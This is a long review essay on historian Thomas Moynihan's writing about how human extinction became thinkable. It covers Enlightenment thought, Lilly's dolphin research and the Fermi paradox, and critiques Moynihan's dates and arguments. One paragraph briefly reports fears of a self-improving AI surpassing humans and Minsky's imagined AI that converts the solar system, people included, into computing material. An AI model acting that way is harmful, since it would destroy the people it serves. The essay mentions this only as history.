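# Thomas Moynihan's Aeon essays on extinction, the long-term future and the history of ideas

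## The essays and the book "X-Risk"

Thomas Moynihan is a British historian of ideas who studies how people came to believe that humanity could go extinct. The British press Urbanomic published his book *X-Risk: How Humanity Discovered Its Own Extinction* in 2020. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. Moynihan has also written three essays on this history for the online magazine Aeon. *The End of Us* is about how human extinction became thinkable, *Thanks for All the Fish* is about dolphins, aliens and whether evolution had to produce minds like ours, and *The Bookends of Time* is about why human actions matter more in a finite universe.

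Moynihan studied English before he turned to history. In an interview summarised in Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, he recalled that the criticism he encountered as a student used history to cast doubt on present-day values, and that he looked for a case of clear progress instead. He found hundreds of books on the apocalypse and none on the history of human extinction. He wrote his doctorate on the subject at Oriel College, Oxford, then worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre for long-term risks. Big Think's author profile, *Thomas Moynihan*, lists his later posts as research affiliate at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and affiliate researcher at Antikythera, a think tank of the Berggruen Institute.

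*How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020), a timeline adapted from the book, leads up to the work of Bostrom and to Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Both philosophers worked at the institute where Moynihan was then employed, which matters for how one reads him. He openly presents today's research on existential risk as the continuation of an Enlightenment project. Harper (2021) took a much darker view of the same tradition in a review, *Elites Against Extinction: The Dark History of a Cultural Paranoia*.

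### Apocalypse and extinction

Moynihan argues that prophecies of the end of the world are ancient, while the idea of human extinction dates only from the 18th century. In the timeline, he writes that the idea "did not, and could not, exist until a few centuries ago."

The claim depends on defining human extinction narrowly, as the permanent disappearance of the species from a universe that carries on without it. An apocalypse, from a Greek word for unveiling, is a religious end of the world that reveals or completes its moral meaning. After the Christian Last Judgement, God remains, souls live on, and everyone learns what history was for, but extinction leaves nobody to learn anything. In a post for the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas*, Moynihan wrote that apocalypse "secures a sense of an ending", whereas extinction "prognoses the ending of sense", phrasing he has often reused.

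If God has fixed the date of the end, people can prepare for it but cannot prevent it, whereas extinction could be an accident, which they can try to avoid. Moynihan treats the discovery of extinction as a moral achievement because people can take full responsibility for their future only once they know that they could lose all of it.

The contrast with religion does not settle the matter, because some ancient writers described the end of humanity without any Last Judgement. The Roman poet Lucretius wrote in the first century BC that humankind would perish. Moynihan answers that Lucretius also thought that nothing in nature is ever truly destroyed and that time makes up for every loss. He attributes this widespread way of reasoning to a much older assumption about nature.

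### Plenitude and recurrence

The American historian Arthur Lovejoy named this assumption the principle of plenitude in *The Great Chain of Being* (1936). It holds that nature leaves no real possibility permanently unrealised. Moynihan stresses that the assumption also had a moral side, because people took the universe to be as full of value as it could be, so that nothing of value could stay lost. The principle implies that if humans died out on Earth, they would appear again, either here later or on another world.

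The geologist Charles Lyell, for example, accepted the fossil evidence that species had died out, which nobody could seriously deny by the 1830s, but he did not think extinction was final. He thought nature was constant over the long run, so he expected the old kinds of animal to return when the old conditions did. "The iguanodon might reappear in the woods," he wrote in his *Principles of Geology*. A few years later, the theologian Edward Nares drew the comforting conclusion for humans: "Here then is no extinction for us".

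Such expectations were less fanciful than they now sound because, as Moynihan explains in *Don't Denigrate The Dinosaurs*, naturalists had no agreed account of where species came from. Many believed that mice and snakes formed from unorganised matter, without parents, or that invisible and indestructible "seeds" of every species drifted through the air until conditions suited them. Anyone who believed this had no reason to think a vanished animal was gone for good. The argument changed only after Charles Darwin tied each species to an unbroken line of ancestors.

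Moynihan (2026), in *The History of Contingency and Future-Oriented Thought*, a short academic book, makes the idea of recurrence more exact by comparing it to rolling a many-sided die. If a die has a thousand faces and one of them stands for humanity, the chance that this face never comes up in 10,000 rolls is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. As the number of rolls grows without limit, the chance shrinks to zero. If the rolling never ends, humanity comes back again and again. Physicists call a system ergodic if, given enough time, it keeps revisiting all its possible states. A non-ergodic system can enter a state that it never leaves, called an absorbing state. Moynihan's example is the extinction of a species. The dice argument therefore works only if the rolling never ends and no roll can change the die. Much of his history describes how scientists came to doubt both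 conditions.

The 2026 book also contains a milder version of the thesis. The book is about contingency, the fact that something need not have come about and need not come about again. Moynihan now says that for most of history people lacked the evidence to decide whether losses on the largest scales were permanent, so they could legitimately assume that everything recurs. In 2020 he had said that they could not form the idea at all. The newer claim is easier to defend, because a single ancient author who clearly imagined humanity gone forever would refute only the earlier one. Moynihan has also narrowed the geographical scope. The timeline contrasted extinction with apocalypse "across cultures and throughout history", whereas in the 2026 book he follows the Western scientific tradition, including its roots in the Middle East, and acknowledges that other peoples thought differently about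 the future. The Kulin of south-eastern Australia, for instance, believed that their universe would end if they stopped exchanging axes.

### Three sciences

Moynihan argues that three sciences that took shape between the 17th and 19th centuries made extinction thinkable. He names them in the blog post and in *Existential risk and human extinction* (2020), an article in the journal *Futures* that gives the scholarly version of his thesis.

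Naturalists learned from earth science that the planet had existed for a very long time without humans, that it had changed drastically, and that whole groups of animals had vanished from it. The French anatomist Georges Cuvier had identified 23 extinct prehistoric species by 1800. The Comte de Buffon, also French, had already tried to calculate from experiments how long the planet would stay habitable.

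Through population science, people came to see humanity as one biological species whose numbers could rise or fall. Moynihan dates this view to the 1720s, when Montesquieu wrote of humanity dying out through infertility. In 1758 the Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus included the genus *Homo* in his classification of living things, which suggested that what happened to other animals could, in principle, happen to humans.

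Probability theory offered a way to reason about disasters that nobody had ever seen. No one can learn the odds of human extinction by watching it happen many times, the way a gambler learns the odds of a die by throwing it. Thomas Bayes's work, published in 1763, made it possible to treat a probability as a degree of belief and revise it as evidence comes in. Ten years later the astronomer Joseph Lalande calculated the likelihood that a comet would hit the Earth.

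The case for probability is the weakest of the three, at least for the 18th century. By Moynihan's own timeline, statisticians accepted Bayesian methods only in the 1980s. Pierre-Simon Laplace, who understood probability as well as anyone at the time, pointed out in 1796 that a small yearly risk of a comet strike adds up over long periods, but he remained confident that civilisation would rise again afterwards.

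Moynihan accepts that the sciences were not enough. People also had to separate facts from values by no longer assuming that the universe must preserve whatever matters to them. He thinks Immanuel Kant, whose *Critique of Pure Reason* appeared in 1781, completed this step. On Moynihan's reading of Kant, moral norms are rules that rational beings make for themselves. Without such beings, there are no norms, and nothing in physics guarantees that new ones will appear.

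### The four phases

The timeline of September 2020 divides the whole history into four phases.

| Phase | Dates | The prevailing view, according to Moynihan |
|---|---|---|
| Indestructible value | Prehistory to 1600 | Ethics and physics are not clearly distinct. Lost things return, and a world without minds is inconceivable. |
| Cosmic nonchalance | 1600 to 1800 | Planets can perish, but the universe is full of humanoids and new worlds replace the old. |
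| Cosmic loneliness | 1800 to 1950 | The universe may be mostly hostile to life. Human extinction is plausible and irreversible, but not urgent. |
| Astronomical value | About 1950 to the present | Nuclear weapons make extinction a matter of policy, and researchers begin to study it systematically. |

The last phase is named for the size of the future that extinction would prevent, a loss that writers such as Jonathan Schell and Derek Parfit stressed in the 1980s.

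These dates describe general opinion, and individuals often differed from it. Baron d'Holbach wrote in the 1770s, well within the age of nonchalance, that our species would vanish irreversibly if the Earth were destroyed. In the entry for 1918, well into the age of loneliness, Moynihan notes that most people still expected humanoids to evolve again. Nearly two centuries separate the first clear statements of the idea from its wide acceptance, so "thinkable from the 18th century" applies at first to only a few people.

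The progress was also uneven. In the 1830s geologists and astronomers stopped taking sudden catastrophes seriously as explanations, which Moynihan says held back the study of large disasters for more than a century. After 1859 many readers of Darwin trusted evolution to keep improving humanity, and they worried more about degeneration than about extinction.

### The popular essays

Moynihan has told parts of this story many times for general readers. The main pieces are these:

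| Essay | Outlet | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The End of Us* | Aeon | 7 August 2019 | How human extinction became thinkable |
| *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* | MIT Press Reader | 23 September 2020 | The four-phase timeline |
| *Thanks for All the Fish* | Aeon | By April 2021 | Dolphins, aliens and other minds |
| *Don't Denigrate The Dinosaurs* | Noema | 2023 | Why people blamed extinct animals for their fate |
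| *The Bookends of Time* | Aeon | By 19 February 2026 | The discovery that time is finite |

Moynihan has also written for the magazine TANK about extinction as a recent idea, arguing that extinction is grave because of the futures it would take away. His shorter pieces for Big Think cover subjects such as the fear of comets, the dream of reviving mammoths and the dinosaurs people once imagined on Venus. Popular Science's *Aliens used to keep our fear of extinction at bay* is probably a reprint of an article he wrote for The Conversation in 2019 about what the silence of the sky implies for humanity's future.

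*The End of Us* was first published on 7 August 2019, according to ArtsJournal's *Does Imagining Our Extinction Change Who We Are?* (2019). The essay is therefore a preview of *X-Risk*, written before the argument became a book. The date is easy to get wrong because RealClearBooks' *The End of Us* (2020), a repost of the opening, is dated December 2020, after the book. *Thanks for All the Fish* was out by April 2021, when Mind Matters (2021), a news site about natural and artificial intelligence, quoted from it.

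The best evidence for *The Bookends of Time* is a social media post by Project Gutenberg, the free e-book library, with a link from Aeon's newsletter of 19 February 2026. Cambridge University Press had put Moynihan's book on contingency online three days earlier. The essay and the book share the image of "bookends" and several sentences almost word for word, so the essay is more closely related to that book than to *X-Risk*. Three Aeon essays by Moynihan are known as of December 2026.

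In these essays, Moynihan moves quickly through short episodes, each with a name, a date and a striking quotation, and draws a moral. *The End of Us* opens with quotations from Vladimir Odoevsky, Giacomo Leopardi, the Marquis de Sade and Buffon, then immediately says that a rational being must acknowledge the risks it faces. *The Bookends of Time* ends on a personal note: "If immortality's price is agency's liquidation, I'd choose agency every time."

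Lyell's iguanodon is a good example of what the essay form leaves out. In the blog post, Moynihan quotes Lyell by name, with volume and page, and follows his change of mind into the private notebooks of the late 1850s. *The Bookends of Time* reduces all of this to one sentence, in which unnamed followers of the geologist James Hutton imagine dinosaurs "one day, spontaneously, returning". The essays have no notes, and they leave some quotations unattributed. *The Bookends of Time*, for example, quotes the view that "organic beings are eternal like matter itself" without saying whose it was. Dates can also be imprecise. *The End of Us* puts Sade's praise of extinction about three decades before 1836, while the timeline has him advocating it in 1796, and a reader cannot tell whether Moynihan has the same text in mind.

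## "The End of Us" (2019): how human extinction became thinkable

*The End of Us* begins with a story that the Russian writer Vladimir Odoevsky published in 1844, then goes back to Buffon, who in 1756 imagined another creature becoming the most intelligent on Earth if humans died out. In the passage that RealClearBooks reposted, Moynihan urges readers to care about extinction "now, as never before", because he expects the coming century to be the most dangerous yet.

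A companion essay for The Conversation, also from 2019, covers many more episodes in this history. Moynihan begins it with the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about why nobody has found any aliens. He argues that people used to believe the universe was crowded, and that they learned to worry about humanity's survival only as that belief weakened.

### Disasters followed by a return

The English astronomer Edmond Halley is one of Moynihan's main examples of the older outlook. According to the essay for The Conversation, Halley thought comets had wiped out earlier worlds and human civilisation had reappeared each time. He also thought the inside of the Earth must be inhabited, because it would be unjust to leave any part of nature without moral beings.

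Moynihan dates the second argument to 1753, but Halley died in 1742. The idea comes from a paper about why compass needles drift, which Halley presented in November 1691 and published the following year, according to History Today's *The Worlds at the Earth's Core*. In *An Account of the Cause of the Change of the Variation*, Halley proposed that the Earth is a hollow shell with a smaller globe turning inside it. He expected readers to object that a globe in permanent darkness would be useless. He answered that living things fill the air, the water and the soil, and asked why so much matter should merely "serve to support its Surface". He was evidently fond of the theory, since a 1736 portrait, which appears in the Royal Society's *Magnetic Halley* (2023), shows him holding a diagram of the nested spheres.

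The correct date doesn't weaken Moynihan's argument, since Halley was plainly reasoning from plenitude. But Halley wrote of "living Creatures" and admitted that nobody could tell what sort of animals lived on other planets. His paper is good evidence that people expected life everywhere, and weaker evidence that they expected human-like minds everywhere.

The bigger problem with the claim about comets is that Halley described no human civilisations that fell and rose again. In *Some Considerations about the Cause of the Universal Deluge*, a pair of short papers from December 1694, he first suggested that a comet's impact had caused Noah's flood. A week later, on the advice of someone he respected, he moved the impact to a time "before the first Production of Man". He kept both papers out of print for about thirty years for fear of the clergy. He thought such a catastrophe might benefit whoever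 came next, because it would bury exhausted ground under fresh soil. His contemporary Robert Hooke fits the claim better. In his blog post on geology, Moynihan quotes Hooke on a "preceding learned Age" that an earlier upheaval had destroyed.

The essay contains a second impossible date. Moynihan writes that Galileo, who died in 1642, declared in the 1660s that an unpopulated world is "naturally impossible" because it would be "morally unjustifiable". An English translation of Galileo's *Dialogue* of 1632 came out in 1661, which might explain the date, but the source of the words remains unclear. Galileo is also an odd example, because in his 1613 letters on sunspots he rejected the view that people, or animals like ours, live on the Moon and the planets. The argument doesn't depend on him, since Leibniz said that nothing in the universe is "fallow, sterile, or dead", and Bernard de Fontenelle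 wrote in the 1680s that no species can "totally perish".

Denis Diderot is a clearer case than Halley. At a dinner in the 1760s, someone asked the French philosopher whether humans would go extinct. He said yes, but added that the "biped animal who carries the name man" would eventually evolve again. Moynihan thinks this confidence that humans would return made extinction seem trivial. He also quotes, without naming him, the British astronomer Thomas Wright, who in 1750 compared the destruction of worlds to "Birth-Days or Mortalities" on Earth.

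### The first doubts

The earliest doubter in Moynihan's account is the French surgeon Claude-Nicolas Le Cat. In 1750 Le Cat described the Earth's history as a cycle of ruin and renovation, but he left it unclear whether people would come back after the next ruin. As Moynihan tells it, when an alarmed reviewer demanded to know, Le Cat replied that there were enough buried bones to satisfy the curiosity of the new world's inhabitants, "if there be any". This joke is only weak evidence that Le Cat thought humanity could end for good, but the reviewer's alarm shows that readers expected an author to promise humanity's return.

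In the 1770s, Baron d'Holbach ridiculed the conjecture that beings like us live on other planets. He noticed that this belief had kept people from seeing that the human species could disappear for good. Diderot belonged to d'Holbach's circle, so for a while the two views coexisted among friends.

The Marquis de Sade went further and wished for extinction. *The End of Us* quotes his remark that "nothing would be more desirable than the total extinction of humankind". Moynihan, in *Cosmic Fichteanism vs Cosmic Sadism*, an essay for the journal *Šum*, traces it to the novel *Juliette*, which Sade published a few years after *Philosophy in the Bedroom* (1795). Sade reasoned that Buffon had counted several extinct species and nature had gone on without them. He argued that no destruction can be a crime, because nature destroys things constantly, and that people therefore had no duty to have children,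 whatever the French state told them.

Sade was the first person to call for human extinction, but by Moynihan's standards he had not fully grasped it. He expected nature to replace humanity with "new constructions", and Moynihan concludes that he had merely inverted the idea of plenitude. Sade imagined a universe always full of suffering instead of good, and such a universe requires a permanent supply of victims.

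### From Tambora to Odoevsky

In 1815 Mount Tambora in Indonesia erupted and spread sulphate particles around the planet. Harvests failed, and famine and cholera followed. In the summer of 1816, storms trapped Lord Byron, Mary Shelley and Percy Shelley in a villa in Switzerland, where they discussed humanity's long-term prospects. Byron wrote "Darkness", a poem in which the Sun goes out and the Earth freezes. Two years later, in *Frankenstein*, Mary Shelley raised the possibility that artificial creatures could outbreed and exterminate humans. In her novel *The Last Man* (1826), a pandemic kills everyone. In his timeline, Moynihan calls this the first proper depiction of an existential catastrophe, because the rest of nature carries on afterwards.

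The idea of human extinction predated the volcano's eruption. In the essay for The Conversation, Moynihan cites David Hume, who wrote in 1754 that humans would share the fate of every animal and vegetable. Mary Shelley's father, the political thinker William Godwin, asked in 1798 whether the species would "continue forever". In 1811 the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge pictured a comet-scorched Earth with empty cities. A newspaper article of 1816 discussed several possible causes, including rising oceans and global cooling, and ended: "Here, then, is a very rational end of the world!" The Shelleys and Byron added vivid stories that reached a large readership.

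In 1802 the astronomer Wilhelm Olbers contributed the mistaken theory that the asteroids between Mars and Jupiter were the remains of a shattered planet. Godwin found it disturbing to think that God had let part of creation become permanently empty. Others calculated the explosive force needed to break a planet apart, treating the end of a world as a problem in physics.

Giacomo Leopardi made comedy out of the same indifference of nature. *The End of Us* quotes his dialogue in which the humans have all gone and "the earth doesn't feel that there is anything missing" (Hear This Idea's translation). Moynihan dates the line to 1836, but Leopardi wrote the dialogue in 1824 and published it in 1827.

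Vladimir Odoevsky's 1844 story is the first account of omnicide, the extinction of humanity by human action. In it, overpopulation and dwindling resources have made people so weary that they welcome a "Last Messiah", who tells them to blow up the planet. Odoevsky also imagined future humans managing the climate and building machines to repel comets. Moynihan values Odoevsky because he saw that the power to protect humanity and the power to destroy it would grow together. Moynihan has since written about both ideas for Big Think, in one piece on the fear of comets and another on the fear that science might unleash forces no one could control.

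### The argument from responsibility

Moynihan wants the history to give readers a reason to act. Across the two essays of 2019 and *Cosmic Fichteanism*, his argument runs roughly like this:

1. Nature does not guarantee that anything of value will exist.
2. Values depend on the thinking beings who set them, so they disappear with those beings.
3. Anyone who reasons takes responsibility for getting things right, which includes facing the risks to reasoning itself.
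4. Human extinction might end all reasoning, so rational beings ought to prevent it.
5. People first worked this out during the Enlightenment, so efforts to prevent extinction carry on its work.

The second and third steps come from Kant. On Moynihan's reading, nobody can correct a mistake without some standard of correctness, and no collection of facts supplies one, so people have to hold themselves to a standard. Moynihan takes the word "vocation" from Johann Gottlieb Fichte, Kant's successor, who published *The Vocation of Man* in 1800. It means that humanity is a project humans must answer for, since nature has assigned them no purpose.

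The last chapter of *X-Risk* has "vocation" in its title. In the extract from it, Urbanomic's *Physical Salvation*, Moynihan turns to Anton Wilhelm Amo, a philosopher from what is now Ghana whom Dutch traders took to Europe as a small child. Amo wrote in 1738 that human learning has two ends, self-preservation and perfection, for the species as well as the individual. Moynihan uses him to separate flourishing from mere survival. (He writes that survival is "sufficient" for flourishing, but his point requires "necessary".)

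The argument is weakest where it moves from how the idea of extinction arose to what people should do. In *Cosmic Fichteanism*, Moynihan calls present-day supporters of omnicide "genealogically illegitimate". He says they can talk about extinction only because earlier thinkers took responsibility for humanity, so they misuse what they have inherited. But people can use an idea without sharing the purposes of those who discovered it. Someone who learned arithmetic from a merchant can use it to argue against trade. Moynihan writes in the same essay that "no extension of facts can, by itself, justify any given maxim", and the history of an idea is a set of facts, so by his own rule it cannot establish a duty.

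The Kantian steps do not depend on the history, but they have a gap. Reasoning commits a person to standards while they reason, but not obviously to making sure that somebody will always be reasoning. In the same way, making a promise commits a person to keeping it, not to ensuring that people make promises forever. Leopardi understood nature's indifference well, and he did not infer from it a duty to keep reasoning going.

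People who stopped believing that humans would always return did lose one reason to be indifferent to extinction, but even this effect was smaller than Moynihan suggests. By his own account, the French diplomat Benoît de Maillet proposed giant engineering works against climate collapse in the 1720s, half a century before d'Holbach. Evidently people could want to prevent a planetary disaster without first believing that humanity's loss would be permanent.

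Moynihan also exaggerates the contrast with religion. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*, he says that nothing is at stake in individual actions if God will put everything right in the end. A Christian who feared hell would have disagreed. He concedes in the same interview that the book gave humanity "too much unique significance", and he now counts the suffering and welfare of other animals among the things at stake.

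AI plays a small part in this history. In the essay for The Conversation, Moynihan reports that Elon Musk and others worry that an AI able to rewrite itself could suddenly far surpass humans and might wipe them out by accident. The timeline also includes the mathematician I. J. Good, who described such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and the computer scientist Marvin Minsky. In 2000 Minsky imagined an AI that converts the solar system, people included, into computing material to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. Moynihan gives these as examples of growing concern and does not judge how likely they are.

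Moynihan's main example of the Enlightenment's heirs was Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied AI, asteroids, climate change and other threats. The university closed it in 2024, but researchers elsewhere continue the work, so the closure weakens his choice of example more than his argument.

### Harper's objection

Disreputable origins could count against the goal of preventing extinction, if respectable ones could count in its favour. Harper, a scholar of environmental studies, points out that the word "eugenics" never appears in the 424 pages of *X-Risk*, although eugenicists wrote a great deal about the survival of the species. In 1909 the physician Caleb Saleeby declared that eugenics would save the world. In 1928 the doctor Charles Bond said that people should welcome the extinction of "the degenerate race", by which he meant the poor. The biologist Julian Huxley warned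 in 1936 that without eugenics, humanity would gradually destroy itself.

Harper thinks Moynihan left this out deliberately. Moynihan describes the eugenic ideas of the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane as a "daring task of redirecting our own evolution", and near the end of the book he recommends "bioenhancement" as humanity's path to the future. The timeline also leaves this out. Its entry for about 1930 praises Haldane for combining ideas about existential risk and bioenhancement, without mentioning what he hoped to do with them.

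All of this happened after the episodes in *The End of Us*, so it does not affect the claim that extinction became thinkable in the 18th century. Moynihan could also point out that many eugenicists feared the decline of civilisation, or of their own class, more than the end of humanity. But that reply would not apply to Huxley or justify the omission. A historian who presents concern about extinction as moral progress ought to discuss the people who used that concern to rank human lives. Harper calls the aims of existential risk researchers "laudable" and asks them to face this part of their past.

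### Temporary and permanent extinction

The philosopher Émile Torres tells a similar history with different dates. In Salon's *We're all gonna die!* (2023), Torres distinguishes a "weak" sense of extinction, in which humanity disappears for a time, from a "strong" sense, in which it never returns. The weak sense is ancient. Xenophanes, a Greek philosopher born around 570 BC, inferred from marine fossils found far from the sea that the Earth alternates between wet and dry ages, and he believed that humanity dies out in each wet age and returns in the next dry one. Christianity then made even temporary extinction unthinkable, because it taught that every person is immortal and that humanity is essential to God's plan.

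On this account, the strong sense emerged only in the 19th century, when religious belief declined among educated people and physicists formulated the second law of thermodynamics. The law implied that the Sun would burn out and the universe would run down to a lifeless state. Torres identifies three more shifts in the past 80 years. Hydrogen bombs made self-destruction an immediate danger in the 1950s, and the theatre critic Kenneth Tynan coined the word "omnicide" in 1959. Other human-made threats followed, from toxic chemicals to intelligent machines. Then, from 1980, evidence that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs showed that natural catastrophes could also come without warning.

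Torres's distinction is useful for sorting the writers Moynihan cites, since Diderot and Sade believed in temporary extinction and d'Holbach in permanent extinction. But d'Holbach wrote decades before the 19th century, which is a problem for Torres. Much of the disagreement about dates arises because Moynihan looks for the first people to state the idea, while Torres looks for the moment when scientists could point to a threat that educated people found credible.

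Torres and Moynihan also disagree about what made human extinction hard to conceive. Torres treats the decline of Christianity as a main reason the idea became thinkable. Moynihan replies in effect that unbelief was not enough, because materialists such as Lucretius still did not see extinction as final. Diderot's example supports Moynihan, since he was an atheist by the 1760s but still expected humans to reappear after dying out.

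Lucretius is a harder case, because some readers take him for an early believer in irreversible extinction. Moynihan answers that the vanished animals in Lucretius's poem are monsters that nature had to weed out, and that Lucretius thought nothing in the universe was one of a kind. The first claim is doubtful, because the fifth book of *On the Nature of Things* describes not only monsters that could not survive but also other kinds of animal that died out because they had neither the strength, cunning or speed to protect themselves nor any use to humans. The second claim is stronger, because Lucretius says that other worlds contain other races of men. He seems to have believed that a species could die out here while people lived elsewhere. Moynihan's definition implies that strangers on an unreachable world would make our own disappearance less final, so this belief would not count as understanding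 human extinction. Someone who cared about the people of this world could reasonably disagree.

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Moynihan says his confidence would be shaken by a writer of 300 BC with as much insight and detail about humanity's future as Toby Ord, much as Haldane is supposed to have said that a rabbit in Precambrian rock would make him doubt evolution. He admits that this is a very demanding standard for a counterexample. A Greek could have understood that humans might vanish forever without writing anything like Ord's *The Precipice*.

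## "Thanks for All the Fish" (2021): dolphins, aliens and whether minds like ours are inevitable

Diderot expected humans to evolve again if they died out. *Thanks for All the Fish* describes a later version of that hope from the space age, when some astronomers expected technological civilisations to arise on most planets with life. Dolphins gave them reason to doubt this, because they have large brains but build nothing. The title comes from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which the dolphins leave Earth shortly before its demolition and thank humans for the fish.

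Moynihan covered the dolphin research of the 1960s in one line of his 2020 timeline. For Aeon, he expanded that line into a story with a central character and shifted the emphasis from the danger of extinction to the kinds of mind that evolution produces.

### Lilly and the Order of the Dolphin

The essay's central character is John C. Lilly, a neurophysiologist at the US National Institute of Mental Health. In May 1958 he told the American Psychiatric Association that bottlenose dolphins were highly intelligent and had a gift for language. Newspapers on both American coasts ran the story, although his evidence was "small and entirely anecdotal", according to *Off the Dolphin Deep End*, a Wilson Quarterly article about the work of the historian D. Graham Burnett.

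Mind Matters' *The Surprising Role Dolphins Have Played in the Search for ET* (2021) summarizes the essay as saying that by 1961 Lilly was claiming to have made contact with the first "alien" intelligence. In his book *Man and Dolphin*, published that year, Lilly was more careful and only predicted that humans would communicate with another species "within the next decade or two", as quoted by Shiga in *Of Other Networks*.

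Lilly hoped that dolphins would rescue people at sea, map the ocean floor and perhaps wage "psychological warfare" on enemy submarines. He also wanted humans to practise for meeting extraterrestrials by learning to talk to dolphins, since a misunderstanding with another civilisation could be catastrophic. He warned that failing to prepare might prove worse than having neglected the political implications of the atomic bomb. NASA apparently agreed, since it provided most of the government money for his dolphin laboratory in the Virgin Islands, according to Inference's *The Social Cetaceans*.

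In November 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake invited Lilly to a small, unpublicised meeting at the Green Bank observatory in West Virginia, where about ten scientists discussed how to search for alien signals. Lilly played recordings of dolphins that sounded like human speech to his listeners when slowed down. Drake later wrote that the group was "totally enthralled", as Supercluster recounts. The participants began calling themselves the Order of the Dolphin, and the chemist Melvin Calvin, who won the Nobel Prize during the meeting, sent everyone a silver dolphin pin. The physicist Philip Morrison remembered the Order as little more than a souvenir, with no officers or further meetings. According to Burnett, though, members sent each other coded messages to practise deciphering alien languages.

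Drake had written an equation to serve as the meeting's agenda:

N = R\* × f<sub>p</sub> × n<sub>e</sub> × f<sub>l</sub> × f<sub>i</sub> × f<sub>c</sub> × L

N is the number of civilisations in our galaxy whose signals we could detect. R\* is the number of stars that form each year, f<sub>p</sub> the fraction of stars with planets, and n<sub>e</sub> the number of habitable planets around each such star. Life begins on a fraction f<sub>l</sub> of those planets, and intelligence develops on a fraction f<sub>i</sub> of the planets with life. A fraction f<sub>c</sub> of the intelligent species send out signals for an average of L years.

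The equation helps explain both the excitement about dolphins and the later disappointment. According to Discover, Lilly concluded that more than one intelligent species had evolved on Earth, which suggested a high value for f<sub>i</sub>. But dolphins send no radio signals, which suggested a lower value for f<sub>c</sub>.

### The silence

Fermi put his question about the missing aliens to some colleagues over lunch in 1950. The Milky Way is more than ten billion years old and about 100,000 light years across. A civilisation that spread at one per cent of the speed of light would cross it in about ten million years, a thousandth of the galaxy's age. The Fermi paradox is that even if civilisations are rare, one should have reached us by now, yet nobody has found a trace of any. Fermi suspected that the journey was not feasible or that aliens did not think it worth the trouble, according to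 Science News' *Humans have pondered aliens since medieval times*, while others decided that aliens do not exist.

The silence was surprising because expectations had been so high. In an essay for Big Think, Moynihan describes how the Scottish minister Thomas Dick calculated the population of the solar system in 1838. Dick assumed that every surface, including Saturn's rings, was as crowded as England, with 280 people per square mile, and arrived at 21,891,974,404,480 inhabitants. By 1926 the cosmologist James Jeans was telling a London audience that life is possible only in a tiny fraction of the conditions found in the universe.

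In *The Order of the Dolphin was dismayed*, an extract from the Aeon essay, Moynihan writes that the group lost heart "as the 1960s opened", when the galaxy turned out to be "no cacophonous cloud of thinking stars". The chronology is doubtful. Drake's first search, Project Ozma, ended in the summer of 1960, more than a year before the Order existed, and covered only two nearby stars, Tau Ceti and Epsilon Eridani, in a galaxy of more than a hundred billion. The silence became striking only after decades of further searching.

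Journalists soon connected the silence with the dolphins. One wrote that whales and dolphins might be far more intelligent than humans but could never build a telescope, because they have no hands. Perhaps the galaxy was full of minds like that. Lilly asked, "May there not be other paths for large brains to take?" *SETI and the Use of Tools* (Centauri Dreams, 2011) discusses a similar point made by the science writer Keith Cooper. Astronomers who listen for radio signals are looking for the products of tools, so they would miss an intelligent species that made none.

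Handless aliens would explain why a few nearby stars are quiet, but they do not solve the Fermi paradox, because a single species with ships and enough time could have filled the galaxy no matter how many others stayed in the sea.

Moynihan also found Soviet writers who thought technological civilisations might give up technology. The astrophysicist Vladimir Lipunov speculated that scientific minds evolve again and again, discover everything there is to know, lose their curiosity and become something like whales. In 1978 the philosophers Arkadiy Ursul and Yuri Shkolenko discussed whether humanity might reject the "technological way" of development, and compared this to turning into "something like dolphins".

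These conjectures fit awkwardly with the rest of the essay. Lipunov assumed that science arises repeatedly across the universe, so he held a version of recurrence. In Drake's terms, he argued for a small L, whereas Lilly's dolphins point to a small f<sub>c</sub>. If Lipunov was right, technological minds are common but short-lived, and our disappearance would be one of many. His theory also requires every civilisation to lose interest before it spreads, and one exception would refute it.

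### Whether the argument needs Lilly

Drake came to think Lilly's work was "poor science" and that Lilly had probably picked out the few sounds that seemed human from many hours of tape. Morrison said other scientists had found the work unreliable within a few years. Mind Matters quotes both men to argue that dolphins are not doing what humans do. Its publisher argues for human exceptionalism and so has a stake in that conclusion, but the quotations come from Discover and from the scientists' own recollections. The experiments also made the public more concerned about the treatment of intelligent animals, which Lilly had not planned.

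Moynihan's argument depends only on a large-brained animal having gone without technology for a very long time. Anatomy and fossils are enough to establish this, without Lilly's claims about language. A bottlenose dolphin's brain is somewhat heavier than a human's, and toothed whales have had large brains for more than ten million years.

If Lilly had been right, dolphins would show that minds equal to ours can exist without tools. Since he failed to show this, the safer conclusion is that a lineage can have large brains for millions of years and never develop a mind like ours. That casts doubt on f<sub>i</sub> as well as f<sub>c</sub>.

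In either case dolphins are only one example. They refute the claim that large brains always lead to technology, but Drake told the press only that it "seems reasonable to believe" technological civilisation will develop on most planets with life. He himself mentioned the dolphin as a reason some experts disagreed.

Moynihan then argues that if technological intelligence did not have to evolve here, nothing guarantees that it will evolve elsewhere after we are gone. This is correct, but it does not follow that such intelligence won't evolve. If the chance were one in a million on each planet with life, a galaxy with a billion such planets would still produce about a thousand technological species. Nobody knows the actual chance or the number of planets with life, so we cannot tell whether other technological species would replace humanity.

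### Dinosaurs and imaginary animals

The belief that evolution was bound to produce intelligence also affected how people saw the animals that died out. In *Don't Denigrate The Dinosaurs*, Moynihan describes Jingo, a 15-foot papier-mâché stegosaurus that American peace campaigners took around the country in 1916. Their placards read, "All armor plate, no brains, now he's dead!" Many palaeontologists then believed in orthogenesis, the theory that a lineage ages and dies from internal causes, as an individual does. They took the spines of a stegosaurus or the coils of an ammonite as signs that its lineage was old.

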